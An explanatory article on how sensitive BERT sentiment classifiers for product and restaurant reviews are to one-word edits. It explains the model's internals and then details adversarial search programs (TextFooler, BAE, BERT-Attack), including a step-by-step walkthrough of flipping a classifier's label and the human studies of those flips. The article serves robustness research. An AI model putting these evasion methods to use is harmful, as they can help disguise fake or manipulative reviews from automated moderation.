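# Sensitivity of BERT-based sentiment classifiers on product and restaurant reviews to single-word changes

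## How a BERT classifier reads a review

Sentiment classification automatically sorts texts by the opinion they express, usually into positive and negative. Companies use it on product and restaurant reviews, which are often too numerous for staff to read. Many sentiment classifiers are based on BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), a language model that Google published in 2018. Others are based on variants of BERT, such as RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but a longer and revised training, or DistilBERT, a smaller version with half the layers. After further training on labelled reviews, such a model can label more than nine in ten new reviews correctly. However, changing a single word sometimes reverses the model's label, even if the opinion stays the same. A flip is a change in the predicted label caused by an edit to the text.

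Whether a single-word edit flips the model's prediction depends on its internal arithmetic. A short invented review, "The tiramisu was lovely but the waiter was cold," is enough to show how this works.

### From words to two probabilities

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the review into subword tokens from BERT's fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Common words such as "waiter" and "cold" have their own entries. For a rarer word, the tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches the beginning, then the longest that matches what remains, and so on, so "tiramisu" might become "ti", "ram" and "isu". It also splits misspellings such as "delicous". It then adds a special marker at each end of the text. Counting the full stop and the two markers, the nine words of the review become fourteen tokens.

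BERT can read only a limited number of tokens, and to save time, users often set the limit lower than they have to. Thakar, Abu Sheha and Thompson (2026), in *Sentiment Analysis of Yelp Review Dataset*, cut reviews off at 128 tokens. Changing a word past the cutoff cannot flip the prediction, because the classifier never processes that word.

Each token next becomes a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. The first version of the vector comes from a lookup table, and at that stage "cold" has the same entry whether it describes a waiter or a beer. Twelve layers of computation then rework the vectors. Belaroussi, Noufe and colleagues (2025), in *Polarity of Yelp Reviews*, go through the steps. From every token's current vector a layer derives three others, a query, a key and a value. To update "cold", the layer multiplies the query of "cold" by the key of each token in the review, which gives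 one number per token. It scales these numbers and converts them into weights that add up to 1. The new vector for "cold" is the weighted sum of all the value vectors:

new vector of token i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · valueⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(queryᵢ · keyⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total. The full operation is called self-attention. Each layer runs it twelve times in parallel with different learned weights, then passes every vector through another small network. The vector for "cold" therefore comes out differently if "waiter" has a large weight in its update than if "beer" does. *Transformer and Pre-Transformer Model-Based Sentiment Prediction with Various Embeddings* (2025) repeats the standard example of "bank", whose vector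 differs between "river bank" and "bank account".

BERT processes the marker at the start of the text like any other token. After the twelfth layer, the marker's vector draws on the whole review and serves as the summary vector. A small component called the classification head converts this vector into two scores, one for negative and one for positive. A final softmax turns the scores into two probabilities, and the classifier outputs the label with the higher probability, so the decision threshold is 50%.

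Replacing "cold" changes its key and its value, so it changes the sums for all the other tokens in every layer, including the sum for the start marker. Unlike naive Bayes, an older method that counts words and gives each one a weight fixed by training, BERT stores no sentiment score for "cold". The word's contribution depends on the words around it, so in general, finding out whether replacing it causes a flip requires running the model again with the replacement.

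### Distance from the threshold

Call the positive score minus the negative score the margin, m. For two labels the softmax reduces to

probability of positive = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

which is 50% exactly when m is 0. Suppose the tiramisu review has a positive score of 1.3 and a negative score of 0.9. The margin is 0.4 and the probability of positive is 60%. Now somebody writes "nice" for "lovely", and the margin falls by 0.6, to −0.2. The probability of positive drops to 45%, and the label flips.

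A second invented review, "Wonderful food, charming staff, we will be back", has scores of 2.6 and −2.4, which give a margin of 5.0 and a 99.3% probability of positive. An edit that also lowers this margin by 0.6 reduces it to 4.4 and the probability to 98.8%. An edit would have to lower the margin by more than 5, over eight times as much, to flip the label.

Probabilities near 100% partly hide shifts in the margin. A fall from 99.3% to 98.8% is about the same shift in the margin as a fall from 60% to 45%. One word can still flip a prediction made at 99%, because nothing in the design limits how far a word can move the margin. A probability of 99% also doesn't necessarily mean that the label is right 99 times in 100. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, explains that probabilities match accuracy in this way only if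 the classifier is perfectly calibrated (a score of 0.95 would then leave a 5% chance of error), and that modern neural networks are typically overconfident.

### Fine-tuning and star ratings

Google first trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and unpublished books to fill in masked words and predict whether one sentence follows another. Neither task involves sentiment. To make a sentiment classifier, developers add a new classification head and fine-tune the model on labelled reviews. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, which for each review is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.51 when p is 60% and 0.01 when p is 99%, so training keeps pushing p higher even for reviews the model already classifies correctly. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label and doesn't specify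 which words should determine the prediction.

Fine-tuning can be quick. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, trained the classification head and all the layers beneath it together for up to four passes through the data, and performance on held-out texts usually peaked within the first pass. Moreo trained only the head, which takes less computation.

The labels mostly come from customers' star ratings. In Yelp Polarity, a standard benchmark, reviews with 1 or 2 stars count as negative, reviews with 4 or 5 count as positive, and 3-star reviews are excluded. Star ratings are easy to collect, but they rate the visit, while the classifier receives only the text. The tiramisu review would be a positive example if the customer gave four stars and a negative one if the customer gave two, in which case an output of "positive" would count as an error.

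It is hard to tell how much noise star ratings add when they are used as sentiment labels. Thakar and colleagues acknowledge that a 3-star reviewer may write almost exactly what a 2-star or 4-star reviewer writes, which is the usual reason for leaving out 3-star reviews. In *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a study of app-store reviews, two people labelled the sentiment of a sample from the text alone and agreed on 93.6% of the 279 reviews they both labelled. This high agreement suggests that text-only labels from people are a better standard than stars where they exist, but most large review sets have only stars.

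### The datasets

Most of the evidence on BERT and reviews comes from eight datasets. Xiang Zhang, Junbo Zhao and Yann LeCun built the two "Polarity" sets in 2015. The 2014 sets from SemEval, a recurring series of shared tests in language processing, label each aspect being judged, such as the food or the battery, so one sentence can carry both a positive and a negative label.

| Dataset | Texts | Size (training / test) | Length | Source of the labels |
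|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp Polarity | reviews of restaurants and other businesses | 560,000 / 38,000 | 152 words on average | stars |
| Amazon Polarity | product reviews | 3,600,000 / 400,000 | typically a paragraph | stars |
| Amazon Magazine Subscriptions 2023 | product reviews | 71,497 in all | varies widely | stars |
| SemEval 2014 restaurants | review sentences | 3,041 / 800 | one sentence | human annotators, per aspect |
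| SemEval 2014 laptops | review sentences | 3,045 / 800 | one sentence | human annotators, per aspect |
| MR | sentences from film reviews | 9,000 / 1,000 | 20 words on average | the critic's overall verdict |
| SST-2 | phrases and sentences from film reviews | 67,349 / 1,821 | a phrase or a sentence | human annotators |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 / 25,000 | 215 words on average | the reviewer's rating out of ten |

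The lengths in words come from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). Because these lengths differ, changing one word alters 5% of an average MR sentence, but only about 0.7% of an average Yelp review and 0.5% of an average IMDB review. Researchers often describe Yelp Polarity simply as restaurant reviews, as *RTD-Guard* (2026) does, but the site also covers shops and other businesses.

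Much of the research on word changes uses the three film-review datasets, so it provides only indirect evidence about product and restaurant reviews. Reviewers describe films and blenders with many of the same words ("great", "awful", "disappointing"), but "predictable" is a complaint about a plot and praise for a laptop.

Two recent comparisons disagree about how well classifiers trained on film reviews work on Yelp reviews. Moreo trained classifiers on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and tested them on Yelp. BERT labelled 69.4% correctly, against 88.9% when it was trained on Yelp as well. RoBERTa got 74.9% against 94.0%, and DistilBERT 80.9% against 90.9%. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) reports 90.5% on Yelp Polarity for a DistilBERT trained on SST-2, whose sentences also come from Rotten Tomatoes. Moreo had about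 8,500 training sentences and SST-2 has 67,349 phrases and sentences, which probably explains part of the gap between the two results. Film-trained models do learn cues that work on Yelp, but even the better result measures accuracy on unaltered reviews, so it isn't evidence that changing the same words would flip the predictions of both film-trained and Yelp-trained classifiers.

### Clean accuracy today

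Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test reviews that a classifier labels correctly. BERT-family models have recently scored from the high eighties to the mid-nineties on Amazon and Yelp reviews with two labels. Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, fine-tuned DistilBERT on 10,000 Amazon Polarity reviews and measured 93.5% on 2,000 others. On Amazon magazine reviews, *Transformer and Pre-Transformer Model-Based Sentiment Prediction with Various Embeddings* reports 88% to 92% for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. On Yelp, Moreo measured 88.9% to 94.0%, which is probably low because Moreo trained only the classification head. In 2019, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the Yelp Polarity training set and reached 96.1%. That figure is still a fair guide to what the original BERT can do on Yelp, because Google has not changed the model since its release.

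Scores fall on harder versions of the task. With a third label for neutral, RoBERTa scored 80.1% on Yelp in the test by Thakar and colleagues, and most of its errors involved neutral reviews. Belaroussi and colleagues tested three ready-made BERT-family classifiers on Yelp reviews with three labels, without fine-tuning them on those reviews, and got scores between 59% and 67%. The claim that BERT scores above 90% on reviews therefore holds for two-label tests that leave out neutral reviews and use training data similar to the test data.

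Large general-purpose language models now do better than BERT classifiers without any fine-tuning. Sada and colleagues tested models given only an instruction on 500 Amazon Polarity reviews, and they scored 97.4% to 98.0%. The paper warns that this benchmark has long been public and may have been in the models' training data. BERT-style models are still used because they are faster. In the same test, DistilBERT took 5.4 milliseconds per review, while the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 13 seconds.

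Clean accuracy counts a correctly labelled review as one success whether its margin is 0.4 or 5, so two classifiers can both score 95% even if one-word edits flip many of one classifier's labels and few of the other's.

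## Which one-word changes should alter the predicted sentiment

A classifier that labels "The soup was good" positive should label "The soup was bad" negative, but its prediction should not change when "soup" becomes "broth". Counting changed predictions is therefore not enough to judge a classifier. To decide which changed predictions are errors, researchers normally use the label that a human reader would give the edited text.

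### Reacting too much and reacting too little

A meaning-preserving change is an edit that would not alter the label a human reader gives the review, while an opinion-reversing change would lead the reader to give the opposite label. If the classifier labelled the original review correctly, it fails when a meaning-preserving change alters its prediction or when an opinion-reversing change does not.

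| Edit | The label flips | The label stays |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving ("soup" to "broth") | Error: the classifier reacts too much | Correct |
| Opinion-reversing ("good" to "bad") | Correct | Error: the classifier reacts too little |

The classifier's original prediction has to be right because a flip can also correct a mistake. If a classifier labels a positive review negative, and swapping "soup" for "broth" changes the label to positive, the new label is correct even though the swap should have had no effect. The attack success rate, the usual measure in this field, is therefore the share of texts the classifier originally gets right for which a search finds an edit that flips the label.

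The term "meaning-preserving" is slightly loose, since a change qualifies if it leaves the review's sentiment label the same. Changing "The soup was good" to "The bread was good" qualifies because it alters what the reviewer reports but not whether the reviewer is pleased. Many researchers apply a stricter test and require the two texts to mean the same thing. Much of the disagreement about published flips comes from this difference.

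Most tests look only for classifiers that react too much. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, argue that this is too narrow. Researchers took the definition of robustness from image classification, where it means that the prediction stays the same under any small change to the input. A program that labels every review positive would satisfy this definition. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska start instead from a linguistic rule, such as negating the opinion, that turns a text into new texts with known correct labels. A classifier with ordinary accuracy p is robust to the rule if its average accuracy on the new texts is at least p − τ, where τ is a small tolerance. Some rules keep the label and others reverse it, so the definition covers classifiers that react too little as well as those that react too much.

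A few edits fit neither definition because they leave the text without an opinion. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska imagine an ideal judge who labels every opinion correctly and rejects any text that contains none, such as a recipe for mushroom risotto. A two-label classifier must label every text positive or negative. If an edit produces "The soup was orange", neither label is right, so a fair test would leave that edit out.

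### Hard cases

**"Great" to "decent".** *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses BERT to propose replacement words. In one example, changing "Our server was great and we had perfect service" to "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service" switched a BERT classifier from positive to negative. "Decent" is weaker praise than "great", but a reader who sees "outstanding service" would still call the review positive, so the flip is an error. "The food was decent" is harder to label on its own. Some readers would take it as mild approval and others as a polite complaint, and a customer who writes it might well give three stars, a rating that Yelp Polarity leaves out. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), which evaluates six programs that alter texts to fool classifiers, treats a similar change, "good" to "tolerable", as one that can reverse the sentiment. The right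 label for weakened praise depends on the rest of the review, and a flip is clearly an error only if several readers agree on the label.

Changing **"poor" to "terrible"** makes the opinion stronger but keeps the label negative, so any flip in the prediction is an error. Garg and Ramakrishnan use the pair to criticise programs that pick synonyms without looking at the sentence. In "The restaurant service was poor", such a program might replace "poor" with "broke", which is a synonym only when the subject is money.

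**"Cheap" to "inexpensive".** Whether this change should alter the predicted sentiment also depends on the sentence. "A cheap lunch near the station" and "an inexpensive lunch near the station" are equally favourable, but "The hinge feels cheap" is a complaint about quality and "The hinge feels inexpensive" hardly is. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) measured how often automatic substitution ignores such differences in sense. They examined 26,600 swaps made by PWWS, a program that takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by sense. Only 20.2% of the new words were synonyms in the sense used in the original sentence, and 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. The texts were news articles, and software identified the senses, so the rate for reviews could differ. Their example could still occur in a review, since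 WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym for "recommend", which doesn't fit "I highly recommend it".

Replacing "good" with "bad" is the standard opinion-reversing change, and a classifier that keeps its label has usually reacted too little. But the replacement does not always reverse the opinion. "We waited a good hour for our pizza" is as much of a complaint as "We waited a bad hour for our pizza".

**A typo that makes another word.** One wrong letter turns "The screen is now working" into "The screen is not working". A reader who sees only the second sentence can't tell that the customer meant the first, so the correct label is negative, and a classifier should change its prediction to match. In "We lived the pasta", a reader can tell that the customer meant "loved", so the correct label is still positive. A spelling checker would miss both typos.

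### How researchers check edits automatically

A search program may try hundreds of swaps on one review, too many for people to judge. Researchers therefore list the conditions a valid edit should meet and have software check as many as it can. Xu and colleagues require an altered text to fool the classifier while resembling the original, reading fluently and keeping its label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, list similar meaning, correct grammar, overlap in characters, and nothing that would make a human reader suspect tampering. They illustrate the conditions with a line from Shakespeare's Sonnet 18. Replacing "a summer's day" with "a winter's day" changes the meaning, "Shall I compares thee" breaks the grammar, and "Am I gonna compare thee" would make a reader suspicious.

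A one-word edit almost always meets the overlap condition. How much the other conditions matter depends on the purpose of the test. Customers often make grammatical mistakes, so an ungrammatical review with a clear opinion is still a fair test of a sentiment classifier. Whether an edit looks suspicious matters mainly when someone wants to deceive both the classifier and a human reader, for instance with a fake review.

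Programs commonly check a swap first by computing the cosine of the angle between fixed vectors for the old and new words, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues built to swap words for near neighbours until the label flips, uses "counter-fitted" vectors. These are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, so that perfect synonyms should score 1 and perfect antonyms 0. TextFooler accepts any pair that scores at least 0.5, a lenient threshold. Chiang and Lee looked at the 30 nearest neighbours of words that TextFooler had changed in news texts. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense, and 27.22 were neither synonyms nor antonyms nor other forms of the same word. These counts rely on WordNet, however, whose synonym lists are short, and swapping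 in a word missing from them can still leave a review's sentiment unchanged.

The part-of-speech check requires the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, so it allows any adjective to replace any other, including "bad" for "good".

To measure sentence similarity, the software uses a separate neural network, called a sentence encoder, to turn the original and edited texts into one vector each, and again computes the cosine. TextFooler requires a cosine of at least about 0.88, and BAE requires at least 0.8. Both compare only the changed word and up to seven words on each side.

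Fluency has two kinds of check. Xu and colleagues use a language model, which estimates how probable a sentence is, and compute

fluency score = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8

where P(s) is the probability of sentence s and |s| is its length. The divisor keeps long sentences from scoring badly just because they are long. The researchers then compare the scores of the original and the edited text. They had first tried a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences, and it accepted strings of jumbled words. Morris and colleagues use LanguageTool, a grammar checker that works mostly by rules. Chiang and Lee found that it misses most wrongly inflected verbs.

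A flipped prediction is an error only if the human label stays the same. No software in these studies checks this, and Xu and colleagues regard the judgement as inherently human. A second sentiment classifier could replace the human reader, but it might share the weakness being tested.

### Why "good" and "bad" can score as similar

Training gives similar word vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. "Good" and "bad" both follow "the food was" and come before "service", so, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out, their vectors are often close together. Counter-fitting corrects this for known antonym pairs. BERT's suggested replacements have the same problem, because BERT fills a gap with words that fit the context. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that for "the food was good" it may suggest "bad", and for sentiment tasks they added a filter that removes antonyms.

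Sentence similarity adds a second difficulty, because most of the sentence has not changed. Suppose an encoder simply added up the vectors of a text's words, with every vector of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Replacing one of n words with a word whose cosine to the old one is c would give

similarity = (n − 1 + c) / n.

For a stretch of fifteen words and a perfect antonym (c = 0), the similarity score is 14/15, or 0.93, which is above the thresholds of both TextFooler and BAE. For a whole Yelp review of 152 words, it is 0.993. These figures are only illustrative because real encoders weigh words unequally, but Chiang and Lee found that real sentence encoders also scored antonym swaps about as highly as synonym swaps.

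Garg and Ramakrishnan's results also show that the sentence similarity score has little to do with sentiment. One version of BAE only replaces words, and another also inserts new words next to the replacements. The version with insertions had higher average similarity on every dataset, but human readers gave its texts the original label less often on all three datasets they judged.

### What human readers decided

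Garg and Ramakrishnan took 100 test texts from each of three datasets and shuffled them with versions that the programs BAE and TextFooler had altered to fool a BERT classifier. Three annotators labelled the sentiment of every text. They chose the correct label for 90.3% to 95.7% of the originals, depending on the dataset, and for 84.3% to 85.2% of the texts in which BAE had replaced words. They were slightly less accurate on TextFooler's texts. With so few texts per dataset, gaps of a few points between the programs may be chance, but the annotators were less accurate on both programs' texts than on the originals in all three datasets. They also rated how natural each text seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. On one dataset, the averages were 4.26 for originals, 3.91 for BAE's replacements and 3.17 for TextFooler's.

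Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger survey. They used nine programs to fool DistilBERT classifiers on IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, and 378 people judged a selection of the altered reviews mixed with originals. Xu and colleagues asked crowd workers about short Yelp reviews, with 50 altered texts for each program and setting. They targeted an LSTM, a kind of neural network that BERT has largely replaced.

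| Share of texts that readers gave the original label | Originals | TextFooler | BAE (replacing words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and Ramakrishnan, three datasets | 90.3–95.7% | 79.1–83.1% | 84.3–85.2% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 88.8% | 85.9% | 55.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, strongest setting | 86% | 69% | not tested |

The column for originals matters because readers sometimes disagree with a dataset's labels even on unaltered text. Across all nine programs, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers gave 28% of altered texts a label different from the original. They did the same with 11% of unaltered texts, so the programs probably account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

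The two results for BAE conflict sharply, probably in part because Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the version in TextAttack, a public library of attack programs. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) also used TextAttack, and in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* they describe its BAE as enforcing similarity only through the sentence score. Without the antonym filter, BAE could have swapped "good" for "bad" and counted the swap as a success. Dyrmishi and colleagues also spread their sample evenly over small and large edits, up to 40% of a text's words, which may have made the texts harder.

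Researchers found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether readers kept the original label, so a one-word edit isn't safer than a larger one. Xu and colleagues found that readers chose the opposite sentiment for 40% of the texts altered by a program limited to one swap per review. They concluded that such programs in a way "cheat", because a classifier isn't showing a weakness if it changes its prediction when the review's opinion has really changed.

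### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues wanted to know how TextFooler's success would change if its automatic checks matched human judgement. They had it attack BERT classifiers on 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. For 100 of the successful edits per dataset, ten crowd workers saw the two versions side by side with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The wording matters because people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ. Morris and colleagues set 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a valid edit, and TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28.

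They then found that people did agree on average at thresholds of 0.9 for word vectors and 0.98 for sentence similarity. They built a version of TextFooler with these thresholds, added LanguageTool to reject edits that introduced grammatical errors, and kept the search the same.

| | Yelp | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1–5), original TextFooler | 3.05 | 3.41 | 3.37 |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), stricter version | 3.94 | 4.06 | 4.18 |
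| Attack success rate, original TextFooler | 93.2% | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| Attack success rate, stricter version | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| Stricter version without the word-vector threshold | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% |
| Stricter version without the sentence threshold | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% |

Most of TextFooler's success therefore depended on lenient checks. The word-vector threshold blocked the most attacks. Without it, TextFooler still succeeded on three-quarters of Yelp reviews under the sentence threshold of 0.98, and on a smaller share of the short MR sentences. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, where changing one word moves a long text's vector very little, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

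The low rates are not exact either. Some of the remaining flips were probably invalid, since the average rating on Yelp was still just under 4. But Hauser and colleagues point out that thresholds this high also exclude swaps that people accept. When they used intermediate thresholds on Yelp, 0.8 for word vectors and 0.9 for sentence similarity, TextFooler succeeded on 11% of reviews.

### Are the published flips errors at all?

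Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label a human would give. Hauser and colleagues reject this for TextFooler and three other programs, including BAE. They estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks on BERT do not preserve meaning.

The estimate has two steps. Crowd workers first rated individual swaps, shown within a few words of context, on a scale from 1 to 7. For TextFooler, 24% of the swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree" that the meaning stays the same), and for BAE only 3%. Hauser and colleagues then counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If a share v of swaps is valid and a share p(i) of attacks changes i words, the share of valid attacks is

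p(1)·v + p(2)·v² + p(3)·v³ + …

With v at 0.24, a one-word edit is valid 24% of the time and a three-word edit 1.4% of the time. Much of the 96% for TextFooler therefore comes from multiplying v over several words. The same ratings imply that about three-quarters of its one-word edits are invalid, which is still a serious objection. The calculation assumes that the swaps in a text are independent, and Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't.

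In a trial run of the ratings, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. Hauser and colleagues then added a warning and an example to the instructions.

Their objection is much stronger as a claim about meaning than as a claim about labels. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave TextFooler's texts the original label 85.9% of the time, with no significant difference from the originals, but rated how well the texts preserved meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" in a lukewarm film review, and BERT's prediction flipped from 60.8% negative to 50.4% positive. The new phrase is nonsense, but few readers would now call the review favourable, because the rest of it is unchanged. By the definition used here,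 that flip is an error. It is weak evidence about ordinary reviews, though, because customers don't write like that. Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler removed from Yelp reviews appeared a median of 4,240 times in the training data, compared with 19 for the words it put in.

Other studies changed the classifier's prediction with better-worded edits. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), crowd workers labelled 100 altered IMDB reviews, and their accuracy was only 2% lower than on the originals. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants changed words in film reviews under strict validity rules and made the classifier fail in about half of the cases, after an average of 10.9 attempts. That success rate counts every changed prediction, before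 a separate group of readers judged whether the edits had preserved the sentiment.

Both studies allowed changes to several words. The clearest single-word case comes from the strict version of TextFooler. A BERT classifier trained on Rotten Tomatoes correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but predicted positive when "film" became "films". The edited sentence is grammatical and gives the same advice to stay away, so readers would still see it as negative.

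Strict thresholds also miss some flips of this kind. Another review in the same dataset says that a film "could be a passable date film", and BERT labelled it negative with 99.1% probability. The original TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable", which is similarly faint praise, and the prediction became 86.6% positive. The strict version found no acceptable edit for this review and recorded a failed attack.

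## Replacing a word with a similar one

The effect of swapping a word for a synonym depends on the rest of the review, so researchers usually search for harmful swaps. A program edits the review, submits the new version to the classifier, and uses the output to choose the next edit. Each submission counts as one query. This search is a worst-case test because it looks for the edits most likely to cause an error, whereas an average-case test applies ordinary or random edits.

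### TextFooler, step by step

Later researchers compare their own programs with TextFooler more often than with any other. Jin and colleagues designed it for someone who can see the classifier's probabilities but not its weights. Suppose a classifier correctly labels the invented review "The noodles were tasty and the service was quick" as positive, with a probability of 92%.

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and queries the classifier with what is left. The importance of a word w is the probability that the correct label loses:

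I(w) = P(correct label | whole review) − P(correct label | review without w)

| Deleted word | Probability of positive | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| tasty | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| quick | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| noodles | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| service | 0.93 | −0.01 |

If deleting a word is enough to flip the label, Jin and colleagues also add the probability gained by the wrong label to the word's score. With two labels, this gain equals the original label's loss, so the score doubles. The ranking of the words stays the same, because a deletion that flips the label always lowers the original label's probability more than one that doesn't. The extra term can change the ranking only in tasks with three or more labels, such as sorting news by topic.

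TextFooler then sorts the words by importance and drops very common ones such as "the" and "were", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. "Tasty" ranks first, so the program looks up as many as 50 of its nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted word vectors. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum cosine similarity, but later researchers have often used a looser 0.5. Suppose the neighbours are "delicious", "yummy", "palatable" and "flavour". The part-of-speech check removes "flavour", which is a noun, and the other three pass the sentence-similarity check.

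TextFooler queries the classifier with each remaining candidate. "Delicious" gives a 94% probability of positive, "yummy" 90% and "palatable" 66%. None changes the label, so the program keeps the one that lowers the probability most and continues with the sentence "The noodles were palatable and the service was quick". If every candidate had raised the probability, it would have kept "tasty".

The next word is "quick". Suppose "fast" gives 63%, "rapid" 48% and "speedy" 45%. Both "rapid" and "speedy" flip the label, and TextFooler picks whichever keeps the review more similar to the original, regardless of which gives the lower probability. If that is "rapid", the program stops and returns "The noodles were palatable and the service was rapid". The praise is weaker and a little stiff, but most readers would still call it positive. If the program had reached the end of its list without flipping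 the label, the attack would have failed.

The search used 16 queries: one for the original review, nine for the deletions and three for each replaced word. It changed two of the nine words, so the perturbation rate, the share of words changed, is 22%.

TextFooler is a greedy search, meaning that it never revisits a change after moving to the next word. In the example, it never tried replacing only "quick", so it would have reported two changed words even if "speedy" alone would have flipped the label. The number of words it changes is therefore an upper limit on the number needed, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no flip exists. Some newer programs, including those in *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) and *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025), restore original words at the end wherever the label stays wrong without the change.

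The ranking step accounts for most of TextFooler's effect. Jin and colleagues checked this on MR by replacing the same share of words in the same way but picking the words at random. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 68.3% with random picks, and to 11.5% when the program replaced the most important words first. The random version was still harsher than an average-case test, because it replaced each chosen word with its most damaging neighbour.

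### Using BERT to propose the replacements

Fixed word vectors give a word the same list of similar words in every sentence, whereas a masked language model predicts a missing word from the words around it. Researchers can therefore use an ordinary pretrained BERT to find replacements that may fool a copy fine-tuned on reviews.

Like TextFooler, BAE ranks words by the effect of deleting each one. It masks the most important word and takes BERT's 50 most likely replacements, then filters them by part of speech and sentence similarity and removes known antonyms. As in TextFooler, if any replacements flip the label, BAE returns the resulting text most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and moves to the next word.

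*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) differs from BAE in two ways. It ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, so the sentence keeps its length and structure. It also leaves the original word in the sentence when it uses BERT to generate replacements. Li and colleagues give the example "I like the cat". If "cat" is masked, "dog" fits just as well, but if "cat" is left in, BERT's suggestions stay closer to it. Leaving the word in also saves time, because one run of BERT gives suggestions for every position in the review.

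BERT splits rare words into pieces, so replacing them takes extra steps. BERT-Attack collects suggestions for each piece, joins them in all possible combinations, and uses BERT to estimate which are most natural. With 48 suggestions per piece, a word in three pieces has 48³ = 110,592 combinations. When Li and colleagues skipped these words on Yelp, the attack was only slightly weaker, leaving BERT with an accuracy of 7.1% instead of 5.1%.

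Using context makes suggested replacements more fluent, but they may still change the meaning. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) includes a film review that praises "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking". BAE changed "powerful" to "short", which fits the sentence but removes part of the praise. Nearest neighbours in a vector space can instead be words that don't fit the context. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a favourable review of a Mexican restaurant called the service "top notch and prompt", and their program changed this to "top buttocks and expeditious". The attack targeted the chat model LLaMA 2, which changed its answer from positive to negative.

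### What happened to accuracy

The table gives BERT's accuracy before and after each program altered the test texts. "After" is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labelled correctly once the search finished.

| Program | Texts | Number tested | Average length | Before | After | Perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Yelp Polarity | 1,000 | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
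| TextFooler | IMDB | 1,000 | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| TextFooler | MR | 1,000 | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| BERT-Attack | Yelp Polarity | 1,000 | 157 words | 95.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB | 1,000 | 215 words | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| BAE (replacing only) | Amazon sentences | 100 | 10 words | 96.0% | 36.0% | no average given |
| BAE (replacing only) | Yelp sentences | 100 | 12 words | 95.0% | 31.0% | no average given |
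| BAE (replacing only) | MR | 1,067 | 20 words | 85.3% | 44.1% | no average given |

An accuracy of 6.6% means that TextFooler failed to find a flip for 6.6% of the Yelp reviews. Its attack success rate on Yelp was (97.0 − 6.6) / 97.0, or 93.2%. Neither figure predicts how often BERT will misclassify ordinary reviews, because customers don't choose their words to cause errors. Many of the flips are also not errors, because the swaps changed the meaning of the reviews.

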